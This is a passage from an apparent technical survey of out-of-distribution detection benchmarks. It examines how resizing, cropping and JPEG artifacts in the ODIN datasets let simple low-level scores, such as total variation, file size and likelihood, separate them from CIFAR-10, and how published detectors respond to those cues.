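The first column of scores compares the photographs with themselves, so any score above 0 comes from the resizing. Switching from bicubic to bilinear within Pillow made little difference. Switching to PyTorch's fixed-width bilinear filter gave an FID of 4.36. That is higher than the FID of 2.98 between real and computer-generated faces when Pillow shrank both.

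The last column is the most relevant to dataset pairs. When both sets went through the same resizing function, even nearest-neighbour sampling barely changed the score, which was slightly lower than with Pillow. Aliasing made the two sets less alike only when it affected just one of them. Careless shrinking of the OOD photographs is therefore a problem in OOD detection mainly because the CIFAR images went through a different process years earlier.

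The faces in the FID experiment shrank by a factor of only about 3.4. When Parmar and colleagues shrank 300 faces, enlarged them again and compared them with the originals, they found that the damage grew with the reduction factor. Fixed-width filters lost more of the picture than widened ones at every size, and at the largest reductions they did almost as badly as nearest-neighbour sampling. The FID experiment makes it likely that a network would respond to aliasing in a 32 × 32 picture. It doesn't show how much this would help a detector, because it used Inception rather than a CIFAR classifier and measured FID rather than detection.

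### Cropping, enlarging and compression

LSUN (crop) and TinyImageNet (crop) have no resizing artifacts, because nobody resized the patches. But a 32 × 32 patch covers only 1/64 of the area of a 256 × 256 photograph, so it shows a fragment of the scene at a larger scale than a CIFAR image would, without the surrounding context.

A patch cut from that photograph and a nearest-neighbour reduction of it both keep one in 64 of the original pixels, unaltered. The patch keeps neighbouring pixels, which tend to have similar colours, while the reduction keeps pixels that were eight apart. Patches are therefore likely to be smoother than CIFAR images, and photographs shrunk by nearest neighbour are likely to be rougher. A detector could reject both just by learning how rough CIFAR images normally are.

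SVHN digits, by contrast, are smooth because the dataset's makers had to enlarge more than half of them. Enlarging a picture fills in new pixels between the old ones but can't add detail. Suppose an edge jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels, which adds 1 to the row's roughness. Enlarging the row fourfold with linear interpolation spreads the jump over four steps of 0.25, which together add only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

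JPEG compression also leaves traces. A JPEG encoder stores colour more coarsely than brightness and divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, generally the finest ones most heavily. Even the highest quality setting loses some information.

People barely notice these changes, but networks can respond to them strongly. Parmar and colleagues saved 256 × 256 face photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, Pillow's default, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The FID between the two sets was about 21, seven times the distance between real and artificial faces in the table above. Compression had a larger effect at 256 pixels than at 512. They didn't test images as small as 32 pixels, where the effect might be even larger.

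LSUN's makers saved its images as JPEGs at quality 75 when they collected them. Parmar and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 generator on LSUN's photographs of churches, and its uncompressed output had an FID of 4.00 against the real photographs. Saving the output as JPEGs at quality 87 lowered the FID to 3.48. Compression gave the generated images more of the JPEG traces found in the dataset, without making the churches more convincing.

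What remains of these traces in a 32 × 32 picture depends on how the photograph was made smaller and whether that happened before or after JPEG compression. Shrinking a JPEG eightfold by averaging turns each 8 × 8 block into roughly one pixel, so the block pattern mostly disappears. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each block, along with that pixel's rounding error. Cropping keeps the blocks at full size, with their edges in a different place in each patch. If someone shrinks the photograph before saving it as a JPEG, the encoder divides the small picture into 16 blocks, whose edges are in the same place in every picture.

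Most of the web pictures used for CIFAR were probably JPEGs before Torralba and colleagues shrank them, so compression alone wouldn't distinguish CIFAR from LSUN. The JPEG block pattern might, because it should be faint in CIFAR after shrinking but intact in LSUN (crop). This follows from how the files were made, but none of the experiments above tested it.

### How were the ODIN files resized?

Liang and colleagues described the step only as "downsampling", so there is little direct evidence of how they did it. They ran their experiments in PyTorch, but that doesn't identify the method, because only some of the functions available to PyTorch users filter properly. They may also have prepared the pictures with another program.

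Everything else is an inference from the files. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) printed examples from LSUN (resize) and TinyImageNet (resize) with visible noise, which they blamed on "broken image operations" without saying which operation was broken. They also cited a tweet by Jaakko Lehtinen, a computer graphics researcher, as another report of the problem. Parmar and colleagues thanked Lehtinen for drawing attention to the resizing issue in their field.

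Cho, Seol and Lee (2021) gave a more specific explanation in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*. They stated as fact that the files were made by subsampling, which keeps some pixels and drops the rest, and that the resulting aliasing made the pictures hard even for people to recognise. Their evidence was a side-by-side comparison of the old pictures and properly resized ones, and they cited nothing from the people who made the files. The comparison shows that something went wrong in the resizing, and subsampling is a natural explanation.

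Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) came closer to testing it in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*. They shrank 10,000 LSUN test images with Pillow's nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods, mainly to see how much detector scores depended on the choice of method. They described the nearest-neighbour version as the most similar to LSUN (resize), but the other three methods all used properly widened filters. They did not test a fixed-width bilinear filter, which in the striped example is almost as rough as nearest-neighbour sampling and could have produced similar noise.

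The software used to make LSUN (resize) and TinyImageNet (resize) therefore very likely filtered the photographs too little or not at all. Nearest-neighbour sampling is the most likely method, but a fixed-width filter is also possible. iSUN may have the same fault, since Liang and colleagues used the same word to describe its preparation, but Tack and Cho printed examples only from the other two sets. A researcher could probably identify the method by shrinking the original LSUN test images with each candidate and looking for an exact pixel match with the released files. None of these papers reports such a test.

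## Can these datasets be separated without recognising any object?

Most of the early pairs can be separated without recognising any object. The method that produced LSUN (resize) left enough noise in the images to separate them from CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues used this noise to separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 95.7%, applying a formula that involves no neural network. Other groups separated several pairs using file sizes or models trained without class labels.

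### The smoothness score

The formula starts from total variation, the measure of roughness applied to the striped row in the previous section. For a colour picture x it is

TV(x) = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j. Tack and colleagues averaged this over the M training images and scored each new image by its distance from the average:

s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σₘ TV(xₘ)|

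Here a high score marks an image as OOD, the reverse of MSP. The detector needs no OOD examples, has no settings to tune, and uses only one number from the training data.

Because the score is the absolute difference from the training average, it is high for both unusually rough and unusually smooth images. Suppose the training average is 100 and most CIFAR-10 images have a total variation between 50 and 150, so their scores are at most 50. A speckled photograph with a total variation of 250 scores 150, and an enlarged house number with a total variation of 10 scores 90, so the detector can reject both. A one-sided rule that rejected only rough images would rank the house number as more normal than nearly everything in CIFAR-10. The two-sided rule does wrongly reject some of the roughest and smoothest CIFAR-10 images, such as an airplane in a clear sky.

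The table compares the smoothness score with MSP when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. The MSP figures are for Liang and colleagues' DenseNet, except the SVHN figure, which is for a ResNet that Ren, Liu and colleagues trained in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019).

| OOD set | AUROC, smoothness score | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 90.5 | 94.1 |
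| SVHN | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 89.0 |

On LSUN (resize), the formula did as well as a trained DenseNet with MSP, but worse than ODIN. On the next two sets, it scored four or five points below MSP.

CIFAR-100 serves as a control for the other comparisons. It contains beds, leopards and many other things that CIFAR-10 lacks, but the two datasets share a source and a shrinking procedure, which left their images about equally rough. MSP separated them fairly well, while the smoothness score was close to chance, so the score doesn't respond to new classes.

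The score also fell to about chance on the properly resized replacements that Tack and colleagues made. Most of the roughness in the original files therefore probably came from aliasing, rather than from furnished rooms being inherently rougher than pictures of single animals.

Tack and colleagues also tested blends of CIFAR-10 test images, on which the score reached 66.2%. In an even mix of two unrelated pictures, each difference between neighbouring pixels is the average of two unrelated differences, so the expected total variation is half that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 image. If the blends were even mixes, halving the total variation was not enough for good detection, because ordinary CIFAR-10 images vary so much in total variation. An AUROC of 95.7% must have required a much larger difference.

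### How rough are the noise images?

Tack and colleagues did not report the smoothness score on noise, but we can calculate the roughness of Liang and colleagues' two noise sets from how the sets were generated. Neighbouring values in both sets are independent, so the expected squared difference between them is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of each value.

Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the expected squared difference is 1/6, or about 0.17. In the Gaussian noise, clipping set 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1. Each of these is 0.5 away from the mean, so together they contribute 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.154 to the variance. The other 38% contribute about 0.031. The variance is therefore 0.185 and the expected squared difference 0.37, more than twice that of uniform noise.

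For CIFAR-10, we can estimate the value from variances that *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports for another purpose. The variance, averaged over positions and colours, is about 0.06. If neighbouring pixels were uncorrelated, their expected squared difference would be 0.12, which is less than in either kind of noise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which lowers the expected squared difference to 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance and ρ is the correlation. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for small photographs but was not measured.

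| Images | Variance of a colour value | Expected squared difference between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, clipped | 0.185 | 0.37 |
| Uniform noise | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, if neighbours were unrelated | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, if their correlation is 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.012 |

On that assumption, Gaussian noise is about 30 times as rough as a typical CIFAR-10 image, and uniform noise about 14 times. Within each kind of noise, roughness varies by only about 2% from one image to the next, because random variation largely cancels out in a long sum. A 32 × 32 image has 1,984 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours and three colours, so its total variation is the sum of 5,952 squared differences. A CIFAR-10 image would have to be more than ten times as rough as the average to be mistaken for either kind of noise.

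In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) confirmed this for uniform noise with an even simpler tool. They saved images as PNG files, which compress images without losing information, and compared the file sizes. Smooth areas and repeated patterns, which noise lacks, make a PNG smaller. File size alone separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 100.0%.

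### Generative models give house numbers a higher likelihood

Generative models provide more evidence. Some of them can calculate the probability density p(x) of any image, called its likelihood. These models seem well suited to OOD detection because they train without class labels and a detector could reject images with a low likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea with Glow, a model that converts images into random noise through reversible steps. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 colour values in each image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. That is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the density. Glow therefore gave far higher likelihood to house numbers, which it had never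 trained on, than to new images of the kinds of animals and vehicles it had trained on.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the same ordering with a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs it. Averaging five Glow models did not correct the ordering, and the gap was present throughout training. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits.

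Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap mathematically for a simplified version of Glow. They approximated log p(x) by a quadratic curve around the mean image, which they took to be the same for both datasets. The average difference in log-likelihood is then

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR-10[log p(x)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour, summed over all pixel positions. SVHN's colour values have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but stay closer to it. The α terms depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise that Glow converts images into. Neither the squared α terms nor σ² can be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN almost regardless of what the model has learned.

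They checked the explanation by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey. This raised the likelihood of both datasets, although the pictures still showed the same things. The formula is a rough approximation, and it doesn't cover the standard Glow or the other two kinds of model. It uses the spread of colour values rather than the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it describes a different cue from the smoothness score.

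### Likelihood and compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues proposed that likelihood mostly tracks an image's complexity, which they measured by its compressed size. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and calculated likelihoods for images from 12 datasets. Likelihood fell as compressed size rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 depending on the model and the compression format. When they trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the correlations were weaker, at −0.75 to −0.78. These figures pool all the datasets, including flat colours and pure noise, so the relationship may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

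A separate experiment varied only complexity. It averaged uniform noise over blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, then enlarged the result to the original image size. Larger blocks made simpler images, and at 32 pixels the whole image was one colour. Likelihood rose with each increase in block size, even though none of the images contained an object.

They also measured how well these quantities detect OOD images when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. In the table, the file-size rule treats larger files as OOD, and the likelihood rule treats images with lower likelihoods as OOD. The last column uses the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average, and is constructed the same way as the smoothness score.

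| OOD set | AUROC, PNG size | AUROC, Glow likelihood | AUROC, Glow likelihood, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 7.7 | 8.3 | 84.5 |
| TinyImageNet, resized by Serrà and colleagues | 54.8 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.3 | 58.2 | 57.6 |

An AUROC of 7.7% means that SVHN files were nearly always smaller than CIFAR-10 files. Someone who knew this in advance could reject small files instead and reach 92.3%, slightly more than the 91.0% that Ren and colleagues' classifier reached with MSP. But the reversed rule would accept all the noise, so a detector that has to reject both SVHN and noise needs a two-sided score. Two-sided likelihood reached 84.5% on SVHN, close to the smoothness score's 85.9%.

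The small advantage on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the test design. Serrà and colleagues compared each OOD set with CIFAR-10's training images, which a model usually fits slightly better than new images. With Glow's likelihood, CIFAR-10's own test images scored 56.4% when treated as the OOD set, and CIFAR-100 scored less than two points higher.

They made their own TinyImageNet images instead of using Liang and colleagues' files, halving 64 × 64 pixel pictures with bilinear interpolation. Halving this way averages all the old pixels, even if the filter has a fixed width. File size and two-sided likelihood scored below 60% on these images, whereas the smoothness score reached 90.5% on Liang and colleagues' TinyImageNet (resize). The detectors were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison of resizing methods, but it fits the view that most of the difference in the older set came from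 its preparation.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a later paper by Nalisnick's group, gave a theoretical reason for two-sided scores. The most likely outcome can almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads. Those sequences are typical of the coin. Similarly, a flat grey picture can have a higher likelihood than any CIFAR-10 photograph without being typical of CIFAR-10. The paper therefore tests whether an image's likelihood is close to the values that are normal for the training data.

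*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity also strongly affects the likelihood that diffusion models assign to it. These newer models generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

### Subtracting the background

Ren and colleagues found a related explanation using bacterial DNA. They trained a generative model on sequences from ten known groups of bacteria, and its likelihood separated these groups poorly from newly discovered ones, with an AUROC of 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. Ren and colleagues called such general properties background statistics.

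A PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST gave the handwritten digits of MNIST a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothes, resulting in an AUROC of 9.1%. Likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pure black pixels. Digits are thin and leave most of the picture black, and black pixels are easy to predict.

To remove this influence, Ren and colleagues trained a second model on images in which they had replaced a random share of the pixel values, usually between 10% and 30%. The replacement damages the shapes of objects but leaves much of the background intact. Their score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

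LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The AUROC rose from 9.1% to 99.6% on MNIST, and from 9.5% to 93.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. Ren and colleagues chose the share of replaced pixels using other OOD images, which for CIFAR-10 were greyscale versions of its own images.

Serrà and colleagues made a similar correction without training a second model, by subtracting compressed file size. Using the FLIF compression format, they raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%. PixelCNN++ reached 92.9% on SVHN but only 53.5% on CIFAR-100. Glow did better on CIFAR-100, at 73.6%, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10's own test images was 61.8%. Correcting for complexity therefore solved the SVHN problem but did not make the models good at detecting new classes from the same source.

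*Resultant* (2024) points out that Ren and colleagues' correction may not help. It widens the average gap between ID and OOD images only if the background model gives the OOD images a higher likelihood than the ID images, as it presumably does for smooth SVHN digits. For speckled pictures like those in LSUN (resize), the background likelihood is probably lower than for CIFAR-10, and subtracting it would narrow the gap when CIFAR-10 already had the higher likelihood. Ren and colleagues did not test on those datasets.

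### A detector without labels on the ODIN files

None of these generative-model experiments used Liang and colleagues' image files. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) used those files, downloaded from the ODIN project's page, to test a detector that trains only on ID images, without class labels.

In the first of the method's two stages, a neural network trains on images with added noise and learns, for every pixel, which direction leads back towards the clean picture. If x̃ is the noisy version of x and σ is the strength of the noise, the network's target is (x − x̃)/σ². The network thereby estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood, which statisticians call the score. Mahmood and colleagues used ten noise levels, from σ = 0.01, which is barely visible, to σ = 1, which obscures the picture. They recorded only the overall size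 of the network's output at each level, giving ten numbers per image.

The second stage is a simpler model of where those ten numbers usually fall for training images. Mahmood and colleagues tried three options: a mixture of Gaussian distributions, a normalizing flow (a reversible model like Glow) and the distance to the nearest training examples. All three can reject unusually small values as well as unusually large ones, so this detector is also two-sided.

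The Gaussian mixture reached 100.0% AUROC and 0.0% FPR95 on all five photograph sets and both kinds of noise, with either CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the ID data, so recognising objects was evidently unnecessary for a perfect score. The nearest-neighbour version's AUROC was at most 0.1 points lower. ODIN had scored lower on the shrunken images, even after tuning on images from each set.

The method did worse on other data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, its AUROC ranged from 95.5% to 99.1%, depending on the second stage. With Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, it ranged from 69.3% to 82.6%. The perfect scores therefore suggest that Liang and colleagues' files were unusually easy to separate, whether or not the detector is also good.

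This is weaker evidence of a low-level cue than the smoothness score. A network trained on 50,000 pictures could learn something about object shapes without labels, and Mahmood and colleagues didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which would have helped to rule this out. However, the recorded sizes keep very little detail about an image, and the low noise levels should make them sensitive to fine texture. Mahmood and colleagues' result is also the only one here that applies directly to the cropped sets, since Tack and colleagues didn't report the smoothness score on crops.

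### What this evidence leaves open

These experiments prove that a shortcut exists, but not that MSP, ODIN or any other classifier-based detector uses it. A picture in LSUN (resize) is speckled and also shows a bedroom or a church, and either property could lower a classifier's confidence. Even when the smoothness score and MSP both reach an AUROC of about 95%, they may make mistakes on different images.

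Gaussian noise is so much rougher than a photograph that total variation should separate it from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly. Yet with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, MSP accepted nearly all of Liang and colleagues' Gaussian noise images, while ODIN, using the same trained network, rejected nearly all of them. The information needed to reject the noise was therefore available from the network, but whether it affected the result depended on the score.

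## Did published detectors rely on these cues?

At least one detector relied on these cues. It accepted as in-distribution 2% of LSUN photographs shrunk by nearest-neighbour sampling, but almost half of the same photographs when they were shrunk properly. MSP's results hardly changed with the same kind of network. One likely reason is that the two detectors use different parts of the classifier.

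### Detectors that use early layers

The first layers of an image classifier respond to small patches of the picture, so they pick up edges, colour contrasts and fine texture. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and the last layer produces the logits. MSP and ODIN calculate their scores from the logits. The Mahalanobis detector also uses earlier layers, where resizing noise should have a more direct effect.

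Each layer consists of channels, each a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Lee and colleagues averaged each map to a single number before calculating distances. The average measures how much of the pattern the image contains, but not where. For a channel in an early layer that responds to isolated bright dots, the average would be a rough measure of speckle.

They found that early layers often separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet and LSUN better than the final features did. They explained this by saying that early layers keep more information specific to the input. On SVHN, adding the earlier layers to the final one lowered the FPR95 of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 9%. (An ODIN-style pixel adjustment achieved about the same without the earlier layers.)

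The procedure for weighting the layers could make the detector more sensitive to artifacts. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to tell ID images from OOD images using the distances at each layer, so it gives the most weight to the layers that best separate the two sets. If the sets differ in noise, those may be the layers that respond to noise. Their alternative, which replaces the OOD images with altered ID images, might not avoid the problem. The alteration is designed to fool the classifier and shifts every colour value up or down by the same small amount, which is itself a kind of fine-grained noise.

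*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the distance that ignores class information. This version detected OOD images about as well as the original. The paper concluded that the Mahalanobis score does not depend on how confidently the network classifies an image. The score could therefore depend on texture, but the features come from a network trained to recognise objects, so shapes may contribute too.

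Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, went further in the same direction. Let F be the output of one layer, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. Its Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

We get the entry for channels i and j by multiplying the two channels' responses at each position and adding up the results. The entry is large if the patterns the two channels respond to tend to occur together, wherever they are in the picture. Other researchers had already used Gram matrices to represent the texture and style of a picture. Sastry and Oore also calculated higher-order versions, raising each response to a power p of up to 10 before multiplying and then taking the p-th root of each entry. This gives strong responses more influence.

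For each class, they recorded the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images that the network assigned to that class. They then measured how far a new image's value v falls outside the range for its predicted class:

- δ = 0 if v is within the range
- δ = (min − v) / |min| if v is below it
- δ = (v − max) / |max| if v is above it

If an entry ranges from 2 to 5 among the training images classified as dogs, and a new image classified as a dog has a value of 6, its deviation is (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2. The detector adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's total by its average on held-out ID images, and sums the results. It classifies the image as OOD if this sum is high.

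This procedure needs no OOD images, so the detector can't learn a test set's artifacts in advance, but it can still react to them. When Sastry and Oore built detectors from one block of layers at a time, early blocks were much more informative than late ones for every network and dataset pair they examined.

### The same photographs, resized in four ways

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Anirudh and Thiagarajan, who shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test images with four of Pillow's resizing methods. Any change in the results must therefore come from the resizing.

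They tested four detectors with ResNet-34 classifiers: MSP, the Gram-matrix detector, the energy score, and their own method, AMP. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, and it doesn't require converting the logits to probabilities. AMP describes an image by its difference from a randomly chosen training image, repeats this with several training images, and lowers its confidence if the predictions disagree.

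Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, both in percent.

| ID data | Resizing method | MSP | Energy | Gram matrix | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest-neighbour | 41.5 / 94.0 | 28.6 / 98.4 | 1.8 / 99.2 | 7.1 / 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bilinear | 47.8 / 91.6 | 34.5 / 92.9 | 46.2 / 90.7 | 13.0 / 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bicubic | 45.5 / 92.2 | 33.0 / 93.4 | 49.0 / 90.6 | 13.9 / 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lanczos | 45.3 / 92.4 | 32.0 / 93.8 | 46.3 / 91.3 | 14.3 / 97.2 |
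| CIFAR-100 | Nearest-neighbour | 69.0 / 83.8 | 52.4 / 89.3 | 38.7 / 94.4 | 51.1 / 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bilinear | 80.0 / 79.6 | 84.9 / 74.9 | 78.1 / 79.0 | 75.4 / 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bicubic | 84.0 / 79.9 | 83.3 / 75.7 | 77.6 / 80.0 | 74.0 / 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Lanczos | 84.0 / 80.5 | 81.4 / 76.8 | 76.0 / 81.5 | 71.8 / 82.7 |

(The paper also prints an average for each detector, but these don't match the results for the four methods. For the Gram-matrix detector on CIFAR-10, it gives an average FPR95 of 25.6%, while the four values average 35.8%. The energy score's AUROC of 98.4% on the nearest-neighbour images may also be a misprint. With an FPR95 of 28.6%, the highest possible AUROC is 98.6%, and a real detector would hardly come that close.)

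With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the Gram-matrix detector had by far the lowest FPR95 on the nearest-neighbour images and the highest on the bicubic and Lanczos ones. MSP's FPR95 changed by at most about six points. Each detector scored similarly on all three filtered versions, so the large change comes from whether the images were filtered, not which filter was used.

The CIFAR-100 results are less reassuring for detectors that use only the logits. With proper resizing, MSP's FPR95 rose by 11 to 15 points and the energy score's by about 30. The resizing method also changed which of the two did better. The energy score beat MSP by more than five points of AUROC on the nearest-neighbour images but trailed it by about four points on the filtered images.

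Nearest-neighbour sampling also damages the content of a picture. Cho and colleagues had complained that even people found the ODIN files hard to recognise. A detector might therefore have rejected a picture of a kitchen because it no longer looked like a kitchen, or because of the speckle, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the resizing caused the extra rejections, so they don't show how well the detector recognises an ordinary photograph of a kitchen as unfamiliar.

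It also matters whether the nearest-neighbour images are a fair substitute for LSUN (resize). Sastry and Oore tested their detector on the original files both with and without the step that divides each layer's total by its average, which allows a rough check. Anirudh and Thiagarajan left out that step in another experiment in the same paper, so they may have left it out here.

| Gram-matrix detector, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10: FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC |
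|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize), without the averaging step | 2.0 / 99.1 | 37.6 / 94.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour LSUN | 1.8 / 99.2 | 38.7 / 94.4 |

The match is very close, but it is worse for MSP. In Sastry and Oore's tests, MSP's FPR95 on LSUN (resize) was 50.2% for CIFAR-10 and 81.2% for CIFAR-100, about ten points higher than on the nearest-neighbour images. The two groups may have used different trained networks. Overall, the comparison makes it more plausible that the ODIN files came from nearest-neighbour sampling or something close to it.

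### ODIN on held-out CIFAR classes

Anirudh and Thiagarajan did not include ODIN in their resizing experiment. The closest thing to such a test is in the ODIN paper, where Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 held-out classes (CIFAR-20). Both sets went through the same resizing, so no artifact should distinguish them.

The table compares CIFAR-20 with LSUN (resize) for classifiers trained on CIFAR-80. Each cell gives the result for MSP, then for ODIN.

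| Network | OOD set | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | LSUN (resize) | 84.9 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 91.8 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-20 | 84.1 → 81.1 | 76.6 → 77.8 |
| Larger Wide ResNet | LSUN (resize) | 81.9 → 49.0 | 78.8 → 90.1 |
| Larger Wide ResNet | CIFAR-20 | 80.4 → 78.3 | 79.2 → 80.4 |
| Smaller Wide ResNet | LSUN (resize) | 79.1 → 51.2 | 77.6 → 88.8 |
| Smaller Wide ResNet | CIFAR-20 | 82.4 → 78.4 | 76.8 → 78.1 |

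The two OOD sets, LSUN (resize) and CIFAR-20, were about equally hard for MSP. ODIN roughly halved FPR95 on LSUN (resize) with DenseNet and cut it by around 30 points with the other networks, but lowered it by only two to four points on CIFAR-20.

When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN for the lowest FPR95 on CIFAR-20, they ended up with something close to MSP, so ODIN had little to offer there. For DenseNet, the best temperature was T = 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged, and the best pixel shift was ε = 0.0002, the smallest nonzero value in the search. On LSUN (resize), the best settings were T = 1000 and a pixel shift ten times larger.

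They related these results to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the pixel-based distance between datasets that they had also used for CIFAR-100. For two sets of images V and W, its square is

MMD² = average k(v, v′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 × average k(v, w)

where k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) measures how alike two images are, from 1 for identical images to nearly 0 for very different ones. They set 2σ² to the median distance between images in the combined set. If V and W come from the same source, images from different sets are about as alike as images from the same set, and the terms nearly cancel out.

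| OOD set | MMD from CIFAR-80 | ODIN's FPR95, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (crop) | 0.43 | 20.9 |
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 0.40 | 22.7 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.120 | 45.9 |
| iSUN | 0.116 | 50.2 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 0.095 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 81.1 |

Liang and colleagues treated CIFAR-20 as the extreme case of their rule that similar datasets are harder to separate. They described CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 as lying "on the same manifold", meaning roughly that their images vary in the same ways. The six sets ranked in the same order on a second measure of distance.

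The trend is real, but MMD can't explain it, because the distance lumps together everything that changes pixel values, including the objects, the composition and the resizing. The effect is also uneven. Going from TinyImageNet (crop) to TinyImageNet (resize) reduces the distance by 0.3 and raises ODIN's FPR95 by 24 points. Going from TinyImageNet (resize) to CIFAR-20 reduces it by only 0.04 and raises FPR95 by 35 points. The shrunken photographs and the held-out CIFAR classes differ in some way that barely affects pixel distance, perhaps in the fine texture left by resizing or in the kinds of objects pictured.

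The test changes both the source of the images and how closely they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five related ones, such as fruit and vegetables, so in a random split a held-out class has on average more than three of its four relatives among the trained classes. Although CIFAR-100 does contain furniture, LSUN's churches and kitchens have no such close relatives among its classes.

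One could object that similar classes should have made CIFAR-20 harder for MSP too. But the ODIN paper's explanation of temperature suggests how similarity could hold back ODIN in particular. When T is large, the score depends on roughly

U₁ − U₂ / 2T

where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. Liang and colleagues observed that when two images have the same U₁, the ID image usually has the larger U₂. The network might give a dog a fairly high logit for "cat" and very low ones for "truck" and "ship", while an unfamiliar picture tends to get similar logits for all the wrong classes.

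A four-class classifier might give a picture of a dog a top logit that is 1 above the logit for "cat" and 7 above each of the other two. For a picture of a church, the top logit might be 5 above all three others. The average gap is 5 for both pictures. The ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of 73%, because the "cat" logit is close to the top one, and the church 98%, so MSP ranks the church as more normal. At T = 1000, both pictures get 25.09%, so the church loses its advantage, and any difference in the average gap can decide the ranking.

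Liang and colleagues showed that the network's outputs for a red pepper from CIFAR-20 were very similar to those for an apple from CIFAR-80, with other classes scoring close to the top one in both cases. Raising the temperature can't do much to separate two kinds of image that have the same pattern of logits. On this account, ODIN gains little on CIFAR-20 because of what the images show, and artifacts need not be involved.

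That doesn't rule out that ODIN relies on artifacts when it rejects LSUN (resize) images. A speckled picture might also produce similar logits for all the wrong classes, and the test did not include properly resized LSUN images. The CIFAR-80 experiment shows that ODIN's large gains don't carry over to new classes from the same source, but it doesn't show why.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The same kind of comparison exists for the Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the same-source pair. Sastry and Oore tested four detectors on this pair and on the ODIN files, using the same ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

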